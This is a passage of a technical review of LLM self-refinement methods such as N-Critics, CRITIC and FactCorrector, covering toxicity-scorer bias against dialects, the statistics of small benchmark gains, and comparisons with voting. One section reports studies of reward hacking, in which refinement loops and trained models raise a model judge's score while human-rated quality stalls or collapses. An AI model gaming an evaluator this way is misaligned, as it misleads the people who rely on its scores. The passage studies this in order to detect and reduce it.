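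This is another reason to distrust the comparison between N-Critics and older methods, whose scores Mousavi and colleagues copied from earlier papers. UDDIA's shift of almost 10 points is larger than many of the gaps between methods in that table. Even the before-and-after comparison for WizardLM-13b holds only if the same version of Perspective scored both sets of texts. But retraining hardly affected the choice of prompts, because only 232 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts were scored as toxic the second time.

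### Dialects and minority groups

Perspective tends to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English and to harmless mentions of minority groups. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in one of Jigsaw's early tests. The bias comes partly from the training labels. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2019 in which people were less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect.

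A false alarm of this kind does more harm in a refinement loop than in a table of results. If the word "gay" keeps a harmless draft above the toxicity limit, the program will trigger rewrites until the score falls, and deleting the word is an easy way to lower it. Nobody has measured how often this happens in N-Critics, but experiments from 2021 found that other detoxification methods did similar damage.

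In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities, meaning the model became much worse at predicting the latter. People who compared continuations of 100 half-tweets also found that quality fell more when the opening was in African-American English. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject.

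Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage. They took a model trained on strictly filtered data and gave it openings in both dialects. According to Perspective, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 22% for African-American English and 14% for white-aligned English. But when people rated a sample of 100 continuations per dialect, the average toxicity was 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. Some of the gap in Perspective's scores was probably due to bias in the scorer.

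These older results come from models that were small by current standards, and the researchers changed the models' training or word choice instead of asking for rewrites. A modern generator may write African-American English much better, but a biased score can still lead a loop to reject text in that dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier, on 10,000 texts in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African-American English and 0.148 for standard English. Part of that gap could reflect what the texts were about, but replacing Perspective with an open scorer doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

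### After Perspective closes

Replacing the scorer is now urgent because Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). After that, nobody will be able to run CRITIC's toxicity loop or N-Critics as published. A substitute scorer would change the critiques, the stopping rule and the grades, so a different result would neither confirm nor refute the original.

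Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These scores are a fixed reference for those texts, but they don't cover new model outputs. Researchers who kept their models' old outputs can still ask people to rate them or run an open classifier on them.

Recent studies already use other scorers. Lee and colleagues measured their bare revision requests with two open classifiers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) scored toxicity with Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, and had GPT-4o rate social bias from 1 to 5. Hartmann and colleagues find faults in all the main candidates:

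| Scorer | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Users can keep a fixed copy | It learned from Jigsaw's data and scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free to use | The model behind the service can change, as Perspective's did |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that accept a written definition of harm | Results depend on the wording of that definition |

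### When a judge's score rises and human ratings do not

Language models that act as judges also make errors, and a refinement loop can exploit these errors without any training. This is called reward hacking, where the score improves but the quality it should measure does not. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested for it on 23 personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, a judge scored each essay and commented on it, and then an author revised it. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author under different prompts.

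The researchers ran every essay under four settings, which varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. They then recruited 23 native English speakers with humanities backgrounds. Three of them rated each version from 1 to 10 using the judge's rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed far above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each version on its own, gave scores close to the human ratings. The inflation therefore came from the judge taking part in the loop, not simply from using a model as judge. The gap was statistically significant when the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not when they saw different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4. Human ratings for grammar and punctuation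 kept rising along with the judge's, but those for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or eventually fell.

The paper prints in full one run on an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. The judge's scores for five criteria averaged 5.8 for the original and 7.6 for the first rewrite. The second rewrite mostly changed a few words in the opening and added two sentences spelling out the lesson about leadership, and the average rose to 8.6. The third rewrite did not change the text, yet the average dropped to 8.0 and the score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so some of the apparent improvement in the scores was noise.

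The critics in N-Critics see the request and the current draft but not the whole exchange, so they resemble the copy that stayed close to the human raters. That should protect them from this kind of inflation, but the stopping rule would still select texts whose toxicity the scorer underestimates, as in the calculation above.

Newer models' scores still track quality only loosely. *PaperAnchor* (2026) inserted five wrong numbers into scientific papers and asked Claude models to review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the overall score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. A loop could use the comments to fix the numbers, but the errors would have little effect on which version it kept if it chose by score. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting with superficial edits raised a model reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers, although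 no human reviewers compared the two versions.

A model judge's higher score is sometimes deserved. *LLM-REVal* (2025) checked 22 papers by hand before and after revision and found that the changes were consistent with the model reviewers' higher scores. The size of a reported improvement is harder to trust than its direction. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a human rater each preferred the refined code in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's scores showed a gap 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, it is unclear which gap was more accurate.

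### Whether several scorers are harder to game

An obvious remedy is to average several scorers, so that a text can't succeed by fooling just one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out when this helps. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own:

score from judge j = true quality + shared error + own error of judge j

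If the parts are independent and the judges are equally noisy, the average of J judges has the error variance

Var(average error) = Var(shared error) + Var(own error) / J

Averaging critics' scores reduces the errors particular to each critic but not the errors they share, so the effective number of critics levels off as a panel grows. For example, every toxicity classifier might miss the same veiled insult. Detoxify and Perspective were both trained on Jigsaw's data, so they probably share more errors than two scorers with unrelated training data would.

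Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. If five judges all score a text at 0.05, the text may be harmless or all five may have missed the same insult. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Searching through more drafts makes the remaining error more dangerous. Apart from any constant bias, the average overstatement in the selected draft is at most

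√(2v × ln K)

where K is the number of drafts and v bounds the spread of the judges' average error. Moving from 5 drafts to 32 raises this limit by 47%. The formula covers a loop only if the scorers stay as accurate on later drafts as on earlier ones. A generator that learns from critiques to replace open insults with veiled ones would break that condition.

Afrin and Shihab also tested averaging on school maths problems, where the judges' choices can be checked against exact answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and the judges selected one. Compared with single judges, the average of five lowered score inflation by 0.107 on a standardised scale and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. The five judges still picked a correct solution for only 10% of problems, although one was available for about 37%. More elaborate weighting did not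 clearly beat the plain average. The generator was very weak and the task wasn't toxicity, so the figures may not apply there, but they fit the theory because the panel reduced score inflation much more clearly than it improved the answers.

Outside evidence can help even in small amounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an evaluator's verdicts kept gaining reward while its accuracy collapsed. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw the same divergence in counselling and creative writing, and delayed it by having a language model write penalties for the tricks it found. Training optimises for the score far more strongly than four rewrites do, so a refinement loop should drift less.

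### Separating the critic from the judge

A sound experiment would use one scorer inside the refinement loop and another for the final evaluation. Welbl and colleagues did this for their output filter, selecting texts with a separate classifier and grading them with Perspective. The separation was incomplete because the classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, also used in a public competition. A held-out scorer should be a different model trained on different data.

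A second scorer will still make mistakes. In the invented example, one with the same error rate but independent errors would score the returned texts at 0.166, although their true toxicity is 0.127. It would understate the improvement, because random errors shrink the measured difference between clean and toxic texts. This is safer than overstating the improvement by reporting 0.061, but only human ratings can show how large the error is.

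Human raters should not know whether a text is a first draft or a rewrite, and none should rate two versions of the same text. They should judge whether the text keeps its meaning as well as whether it is toxic. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per setting, oversampling high-scoring texts and correcting for this with weights. A refinement loop also needs a good sample of the texts that passed, because these include the toxic ones the scorer missed. If 22% of returned texts were toxic, a random sample of 300 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

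The choice of raters also matters. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the authors themselves scored 1,200 texts without knowing their source, and found that their model judge accepted replies that merely elaborated on the instruction. Hiding the source prevents favouritism, but outside raters would be more convincing. For toxicity, the raters should include people who know the dialects and groups in the texts, and the results should report the raters' disagreements instead of averaging their scores.

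## Does the loop correct short factual answers?

N-Critics raised exact-match scores on three sets of short factual questions, by 4.9, 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points. Only the largest gain, taken on its own, is likely to exceed sampling chance. The experiment cannot show whether the gains came from criticism, a second model's knowledge or extra attempts, because it did not compare the loop with a vote or with the second model answering alone.

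### Three sets of 400 questions

Mousavi and colleagues drew 400 questions at random from each of three datasets:

- TriviaQA contains general-knowledge trivia questions.
- AmbigNQ lists several accepted answers for questions whose wording is ambiguous.
- HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

Llama-70b wrote the answers, and the critics were Llama-70b itself and WizardLM-70b. WizardLM-70b is a variant of LLaMA, so it probably shares many of the generator's gaps in knowledge.

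| Dataset | EM before | EM after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.15 | 78.02 | 79.35 | 84.67 |
| AmbigNQ | 48.79 | 50.93 | 60.03 | 62.54 |
| HotpotQA | 41.75 | 43.13 | 50.91 | 52.56 |

A loop can raise EM without correcting any facts, because shortening "the Wonderbra company" to "Wonderbra" may change an answer's EM score from 0 to 1. Such trimming raises F1 less than EM, since the longer answer already earns partial credit. Here F1 rose slightly more than EM on all three datasets, which suggests that the generator replaced wrong answers rather than only trimming correct ones.

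The reference answers also contain errors. Gou and colleagues examined a sample of CRITIC's HotpotQA answers that had been marked wrong, and attributed 49% of them to labels that were ambiguous, incorrect or out of date. A gain of 1.4 points is small by comparison.

It is also unclear what the "before" scores measure, because Mousavi and colleagues label them "Vanilla" without defining the term. Gou and colleagues use the same word for a direct answer with no written reasoning, whereas the first draft in N-Critics includes reasoning. If "Vanilla" means a direct answer here too, the gains combine the effect of reasoning with the effect of the critics. In Gou and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-70b, adding reasoning raised EM by 5.0 points on AmbigNQ but lowered it by 3.5 on TriviaQA and 2.0 on HotpotQA, so the gains could overstate or understate the critics' effect.

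### How much could be chance

A score on 400 questions is an estimate of the score on the whole dataset. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is ±4.3 points for the first TriviaQA score (p = 0.7315) and ±4.9 points for the first AmbigNQ score. Each EM score is therefore uncertain by four to five points, which is about as large as the biggest gain and well above the other two gains.

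This calculation is too pessimistic about the gains, however, if the same questions appear before and after refinement. A hard question lowers both scores, so it adds little noise to the difference between them. A paired test uses only the questions where the outcome changed. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. With R rescues and D regressions among n questions,

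gain = (R − D) / n

z = (R − D) / √(R + D)

If rewriting were equally likely to help or harm, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the loop corrected 40 wrong TriviaQA answers and made 20 right ones wrong. The gain would be 5 points and z would be 2.6, which is good evidence of an improvement. If it corrected 20 HotpotQA answers and made 14 wrong, the gain would be 1.5 points, but z would be only 1.0, which is within that range.

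Mousavi and colleagues do not report R or D, but the net gain determines the largest number of answers that could have changed for the result to remain statistically significant.

| Dataset | Gain in EM | Net gain in questions, out of 400 | Most changes (R + D) for a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.87 | 19.5 | about 99 |
| AmbigNQ | 2.14 | 8.6 | about 19 |
| HotpotQA | 1.38 | 5.5 | about 8 |

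The TriviaQA gain would be significant even if many answers had switched between right and wrong. The HotpotQA gain would be significant only if no more than about 8 of 400 answers had switched. So few switches seem implausible for a generator that samples at a temperature of 0.7 and rewrites up to three times. The AmbigNQ gain is nearly as fragile. Across the three datasets, the net gain was about 34 questions out of 1,200, which would be significant with up to about 290 switches. The loop therefore probably improved accuracy overall, but the evidence for each of the smaller gains, on HotpotQA and AmbigNQ, is weak.

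If 400 answers each score 0 or 1, their average must be a multiple of 0.25, but five of the six EM scores are not. Averaging over several runs could produce other values, but fewer than ten runs cannot give 78.02. The program may have dropped some questions, such as those without a readable answer. The paper does not explain how the scores were averaged.

Repeated runs would not remove the uncertainty, because they reuse the same questions. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) scores eight answers to each of 327 questions, 2,616 in total, and correctly treats the answers to one question as a cluster when calculating margins of error.

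### Checking the comparison with CRITIC

Mousavi and colleagues write that N-Critics achieved the best F1 on all three datasets and the best EM on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. But in their table, CRITIC has a higher F1 on AmbigNQ (64.9, compared with 62.54 for N-Critics). N-Critics leads on F1 in the other two datasets and on EM in all three, so they may have swapped the two measures in the text.

A bigger problem is that Mousavi and colleagues copied the rival scores from Gou and colleagues and labelled them all "ChatGPT". In the revised version of *CRITIC*, which cites papers from October 2023, only the TriviaQA scores belong to ChatGPT. All 16 AmbigNQ and HotpotQA scores match those of text-davinci-003, an earlier and generally weaker model. ChatGPT's scores with CRITIC are higher on both datasets. Mousavi and colleagues may have used an earlier version with different figures, so the mismatch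 may not be their mistake, but it changes the ranking.

| F1 | N-Critics | CRITIC, as N-Critics lists it | CRITIC with ChatGPT | CRITIC with Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 84.67 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| AmbigNQ | 62.54 | 64.9 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 52.56 | 50.5 | 52.9 | 49.6 |

N-Critics still leads CRITIC with ChatGPT on TriviaQA, but trails it by 12 points on AmbigNQ and roughly ties with it on HotpotQA. The last column is the fairest comparison, because the Llama-70b in N-Critics is presumably Llama-2-70b, the only Llama of that size at the time. In that column, N-Critics leads on two datasets and trails by 11.6 points on AmbigNQ. CRITIC also used a search engine, which N-Critics deliberately avoided.

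N-Critics leads CRITIC on HotpotQA because it started from a higher baseline. Before any refinement, Llama-70b scored 41.75 EM and 50.91 F1 in the N-Critics experiment, already above the 38.7 and 50.5 listed for CRITIC. In Gou and colleagues' own tests, Llama-2-70b answering directly scored only 31.5 and 41.6. The two baselines seem to use the same model, so the gap of ten EM points between them must come from something other than critics, such as the choice of questions, the prompts or the way the program extracts an answer.

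### Criticism or borrowed knowledge

A critic can improve a factual answer by pointing out a mistake, as one did in the Wonderbra example, or by supplying the right answer, as another did. If most corrections come from supplied answers, the loop mainly combines information from two models, and the generator could benefit just as much from seeing WizardLM-70b's answer without the criticism.

Borrowing alone could explain the whole gain on TriviaQA. Suppose that Llama-70b and WizardLM-70b each answer 73% of the questions correctly, and that the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5. Both would then be right on 63% of the questions and both wrong on 17%, leaving 20% where only one is right. If the generator chose at random in those cases, it would stay at 73%, but if it picked the right answer three times out of four, it would reach 78%, about what N-Critics scored. These inputs are invented,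 because the paper does not report how WizardLM-70b scores by itself. If it scored 78% or more, one call to it could provide the accuracy that the loop takes up to ten calls to reach.

Small critics such as Koala-13b and Vicuna-13b failed on this task, which fits this explanation. A 13-billion-parameter model probably contains few facts that a 70-billion-parameter model lacks, so its feedback can add little information.

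Small critics can be useful on other tasks. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, improved the answers of Phi-4-14B. Across the paper's reasoning and alignment tasks, the benefit of weak critics held up as the computing budget grew, so it did not come only from drawing more answers. Reasoning errors are often visible in the text, and a critic can spot one without knowing anything the generator doesn't. The paper also found that a good critique could help a draft it was not written for, which suggests that part of a critique's value lies in general guidance about the problem rather than a diagnosis of one answer.

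To separate the two effects, an experimenter could forbid critics to name an answer, or delete any answer they name before the generator sees their comments. If the gain disappeared, it probably came from the critics' knowledge of the answer. In the reverse test, the generator would receive the second model's answer without the criticism.

### What else ten calls could buy

N-Critics makes up to ten model calls per question, so a fair test would spend ten calls on simpler methods too.

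| Use of ten calls | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Ten answers from Llama-70b, then a vote | Whether extra attempts by the generator are enough |
| Five answers from each model, then a vote | Whether a second model helps without any comments |
| Ten answers from WizardLM-70b, then a vote | Whether the critic does as well alone |
| One draft and nine rewrites without critiques | Whether the comments add anything to a request to reconsider |

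Researchers call the first method self-consistency. It helps only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. A vote over nine answers is then right 73% of the time. If the percentages are swapped, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than taking a single answer. More generally, Choi and colleagues prove that with enough independent answers, a vote almost always returns the right answer if it is the most probable one, even if its probability is far below half.

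That condition fails whenever a model has firmly learned a false fact. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes research in which the accuracy of voting rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. This can happen with a mixture of questions, because adding votes makes the correct answer more likely to win on some questions and less likely on others. Voting also requires a program to recognise "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as the same answer, and such matching is harder for free text than for numbers.

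Gou and colleagues ran two of these controls on the same three datasets, but N-Critics leaves them out of its comparison. One was a vote over 10 answers for the OpenAI models and 20 for Llama-2-70b. The other was CRITIC without its search engine, so that a single model criticises its own answer from memory. The table shows the change in EM relative to a single answer with written reasoning, except in the last row, where the change is relative to the undefined "Vanilla" score.

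| Method | Generator | TriviaQA | AmbigNQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | text-davinci-003 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Vote | ChatGPT | +2.5 | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| Vote | Llama-2-70b | −1.5 | −2.5 | +6.5 |
| Self-critique without search | text-davinci-003 | −0.1 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Self-critique without search | ChatGPT | +0.6 | +3.4 | +0.4 |
| Self-critique without search | Llama-2-70b | −1.0 | −4.0 | +1.5 |
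| N-Critics | Llama-70b | +4.9 | +2.1 | +1.4 |

On HotpotQA, voting improved two of the three models more than N-Critics improved Llama-70b. On TriviaQA, N-Critics produced a larger gain than any vote or self-critique in the table, which is the best sign that the second model helped there. However, most of these differences are within sampling error, and nobody has run all the methods on the same questions with the same prompts.

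### Tests in mathematics

Later researchers have compared refinement with voting more carefully, usually on mathematics, where a program can easily match answers. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. A model writes eight solutions and puts each through four rounds of refinement, and a vote then picks the final answer. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and then corrects it. The researchers also ran a version without the critique step.

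| Model and test | Vote over eight solutions | Rewriting without critiques, then a vote | Rewriting with critiques, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Model calls per problem | 8 | 72 | 104 |

The full method clearly beats the vote, but it uses 13 times as many calls. Bilal and colleagues give both methods the same number of starting solutions rather than the same number of calls. They argue that a larger vote would add little because new solutions mostly repeat old ideas. On one set of competition problems, 32 attempts contained only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning, compared with 1.2 for two attempts. The argument is reasonable, but a vote over 104 solutions would have tested it directly.

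The middle column is more relevant to N-Critics. The smaller model gained 28.6 points on MATH500, 26.2 from rewriting without critiques and 2.4 from the critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on the same test, and nearly half of its gain came from the critiques. Critiques helped in all four comparisons, but they added at most 2.4 points and required 32 extra calls.

Voting also did better than self-critique in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. For Qwen3-8B, a vote over 64 answers raised average accuracy from 50.0% to 52.2%, while one round of the study's self-reflection left it at 50.1%. This comparison isn't equal either, because the vote used far more computation. Still, it shows that a model may gain little from a single request to review its own work.

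Ma and Zhang gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models. A base model produced 16 solutions and took a vote. A second model, the helper, then produced eight solutions, and if at least a set number of them agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote's. Ma and Zhang also tested the helper alone, which is the most important control missing from N-Critics.

A more accurate helper often improved a weaker base model. When five of the helper's eight solutions had to agree, it corrected 9 wrong answers per 100 cases. But the combination did not clearly beat the helper alone, even when the helper had only eight solutions to vote on. With the weakest model as the base, the combination used 24 solutions but scored lower than the helper's eight at every threshold. The weak model's vote lowered the score because the rule kept it whenever the helper's solutions disagreed.

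The helper in this experiment supplied answers rather than comments, so the result is about using the helper's knowledge and is only weak evidence about criticism. The result also makes WizardLM-70b's missing score more important for N-Critics, because a gain over Llama-70b doesn't justify combining the models if WizardLM-70b would have done as well alone.

Ma and Zhang also found a limit on any method that only chooses among existing answers. When the vote was wrong, the 16 solutions included the right answer in only 43% of cases. New information can overcome this limit. When the base model wrote programs and the researchers ran them, accepting a result if at least six of eight matched corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases without making any right answers wrong. Asking the same model for more reasoning rarely changed the vote.

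### Tests on factual questions

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 self-correction methods. Its HotpotQA results are averages over models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Outside information | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (baseline) | No | 80.8 | – |
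| One answer with written reasoning | No | 83.3 | +2.5 |
| RCI (find problems, then improve) | No | 79.7 | −1.1 |
| CoVe (write and answer checking questions) | No | 83.0 | +2.3 |
| Self-Refine | No | 85.5 | +4.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | 69.5 | −11.2 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | 88.0 | +7.2 |
| RARR | Yes | 85.5 | +4.7 |
| RATT | Yes | 79.6 | −1.2 |

These scores are much higher than those in the N-Critics experiment partly because the grading differs. People or GPT-4o judged unclear answers, so a correct answer in unexpected words could still count.

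In CorrectBench, only three of the seven correction methods did better than a single answer with written reasoning, and two of those three used outside information. The third, Self-Refine, scored 2.2 points higher than written reasoning, but with about 100 questions per dataset, that margin could easily be chance. CorrectBench also has no voting or repeated-sampling baseline, so its results don't show whether using Self-Refine's extra calls to generate more answers would have worked better.

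In a separate test, Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply CoVe to HotpotQA answers that were already known to be right or wrong. It corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. These rates sound excellent, but the net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

break-even accuracy = correction rate / (correction rate + spoiling rate) = 52.1 / (52.1 + 6.7) ≈ 89%

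At these rates, CoVe would help a model that starts below 89% and harm one that starts above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's baseline on HotpotQA was 88.3%, so it would gain almost nothing. The answers in this test apparently came from several models, many of them weaker than Claude, so some of the corrections may again come from a strong model using its own knowledge to replace a weaker model's answer.

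The results for debate on knowledge questions are mixed. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that self-consistency beat debate with an equal number of responses. In experiments by Choi and colleagues on professional medicine, one of their most knowledge-heavy tasks, the best form of debate beat the vote by 81.6% to 79.4% with Qwen2.5-7B but lost by 80.2% to 82.0% with Llama-3.1-8B. In *MADIAVE*, debate narrowly beat a vote with the same number of calls, and its advantage was clearest for product properties that were harder to infer.

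The rule for ending a discussion may also matter. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared debates that end in a vote with debates that continue until enough models agree. Consensus did better on knowledge tasks, by up to 2.8%, and voting did better on reasoning tasks, by up to 13.2%. The paper suggests that having to agree encourages models to check facts. Both methods include discussion, so the comparison does not show that discussion is better than drawing independent answers.

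*EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of several critics. Four small models answer a question, two of them copies of Llama-3.1-8B with different prompts. Each then reviews the anonymised answers, scores them and lists specific problems. A final model writes one answer from the candidates and the reviews, and a last step labels claims without changing the answer. The system makes ten calls in total, the same as the N-Critics maximum.

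On the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this system scored 76.2%, compared with 62.8% for a single model with eight billion parameters. It also beat self-consistency and a majority vote. When Kumar removed the reviews, so that the final model still saw all four answers but no criticism, accuracy fell by 7.6 points. More than half of the 13.4-point gain therefore depended on the reviews. The version without reviews also made four fewer model calls, so a complete control would have used those calls to generate four more answers.

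TruthfulQA is an unusually favourable test for critics. Each question has a popular false answer. When most models give that answer, a vote returns it, but a single critic that recognises the misconception can still change the outcome. The question also lists the possible answers, so the critic only has to recognise the true one, whereas on TriviaQA or HotpotQA at least one model in the N-Critics loop has to recall the answer unaided.

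## Long answers, and critics that look things up

A long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to industrial documents such as equipment lists. They add that real errors cluster, because one early misreading can introduce errors into everything that depends on it, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

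A critic that passes or fails a long answer as a whole gives the generator little information about what to fix. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 18 are true. A verdict of "unsatisfactory" is correct but doesn't identify the two false claims. If the generator rewrites everything, corrects both and introduces errors into two of the true claims, the new answer still has two false claims. A critic for long text therefore has to split the text into claims, check each one and return only those that fail, so that the generator can leave the rest unchanged.

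### From checking questions to web searches

Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) and RARR, mentioned earlier for their HotpotQA scores, are early forms of this approach. Huang (2026) reviews both in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In CoVe, the model writes a draft, writes questions to test it, answers those questions separately and then revises. Answering them separately helps because a model that rereads its draft tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Separate answers can expose a claim that the model would reject if asked directly, such as the false factorisation of 9677.

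RARR searches for outside evidence on each claim, checks whether the evidence agrees and edits the claims that lack support, while trying to keep what the writer meant. Huang reports a comparison in which RARR and EFEC, an editor trained for the task, received the same evidence. On answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the share of text that the evidence supported rose by 12.9 points with EFEC and by 8.0 with RARR. But an editor can easily raise this share by replacing the text with whatever the sources contain, and EFEC fully preserved the original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

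CRITIC lets the generator use a search engine. Gou and colleagues prompt the model to look for problems with its answer, and in particular to check whether it is plausible and true. The model writes a Google query, and the program adds up to 400 characters from the top page to the prompt. The model can search again, up to seven times, before it states the problem and writes a corrected answer.

Gou and colleagues tested this in early 2023 on 500 questions from each of the three short-answer datasets that N-Critics later used. The table shows F1 averaged over the datasets.

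| Method | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, with written reasoning | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Searching while writing the answer (ReAct) | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| CRITIC without search | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| CRITIC | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| CRITIC, revising only the wrong answers | 70.0 | 74.5 |

With search, CRITIC raised text-davinci-003's score by 5.6 points and ChatGPT's by 7.7. When the models wrote the evidence from memory instead, the changes were −0.03 and +2.33. Most of the benefit therefore came from the search results, as it did from Perspective's scores in the toxicity experiment. But search alone wasn't enough, since ReAct, which searches while composing the answer, scored about the same as no search. A draft may help because it gives the model something specific to look up.

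The method in the last row requires the reference answers, but its result shows that CRITIC lost about 4.7 points with each model by also revising answers that were already right.

CRITIC may also have used too little retrieved text. Huang describes an experiment in which GPT-4 answered questions about current facts using search results. Raising the number of results in the prompt from one to five improved accuracy by 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0. But more text doesn't guarantee better evidence, because several pages may copy one article, and a page naming the previous holder of an office can support an answer that is now false.

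### FactCorrector, step by step

IBM Research published *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues) in January 2026. It combines these ideas in a method that works on a finished answer.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a short sentence with one piece of information.
2. The model replaces pronouns and incomplete names, because nobody can check "she won it two years later" without knowing who won what.
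3. The model writes a Google query for each claim, and the program collects the top results, with up to 4,000 characters from each linked page.
4. A relation model compares the claims with the passages, and the passages with one another. It labels each pair as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated, and gives a probability.
5. The program combines these probabilities into an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. A claim above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one at exactly 0.5 as unverified.
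6. The rewriting model receives the false claims with the related passages, plus a list of the unverified claims. It corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones.
7. The program scores the new version. If the score has risen, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle repeats until the score reaches a set threshold. If not, the program keeps the old version and stops.

Every claim starts with a score of 0.5 and a passage from a reliable source with 0.99, so a claim stays unverified if the search finds nothing relevant. The method also compares passages with one another, so strong evidence can lower the score of a doubtful page. RAC, a closely related method, corrects each claim using only the passages found for that claim. The last step also avoids a weakness of N-Critics, which can return a final draft that no critic has scored.

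The number of comparisons grows with the number of claims times the number of passages, so 20 claims and 50 passages need about 1,000 model calls per round, compared with 21 for a full N-Critics run for toxicity.

The score in the last step is factual precision. If an answer makes n claims and the evidence supports S of them,

precision = S / n

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

K is the number of supported claims expected from a full answer. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per answer in each dataset. F1 at K combines precision and recall as F1 does for short answers, but it counts claims instead of words.

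### More precise, but at what cost?

The main test used 200 answers from VELI5, a dataset the researchers built from explanations on Reddit and deliberately false answers written by a language model. FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 21 points across four open models. RAC raised it by 16, and telling the models to correct the answers from memory raised it by 17.

That result is surprisingly strong for a method that doesn't look anything up. The table compares the method with FactCorrector on VELI5, 183 biographies written by ChatGPT, and 200 answers to questions from the AskHistorians forum. Each figure is the average relative gain in precision, which is the change divided by the mean of the scores before and after.

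| Model | VELI5, memory | VELI5, FactCorrector | Biographies, memory | Biographies, FactCorrector | History, memory | History, FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
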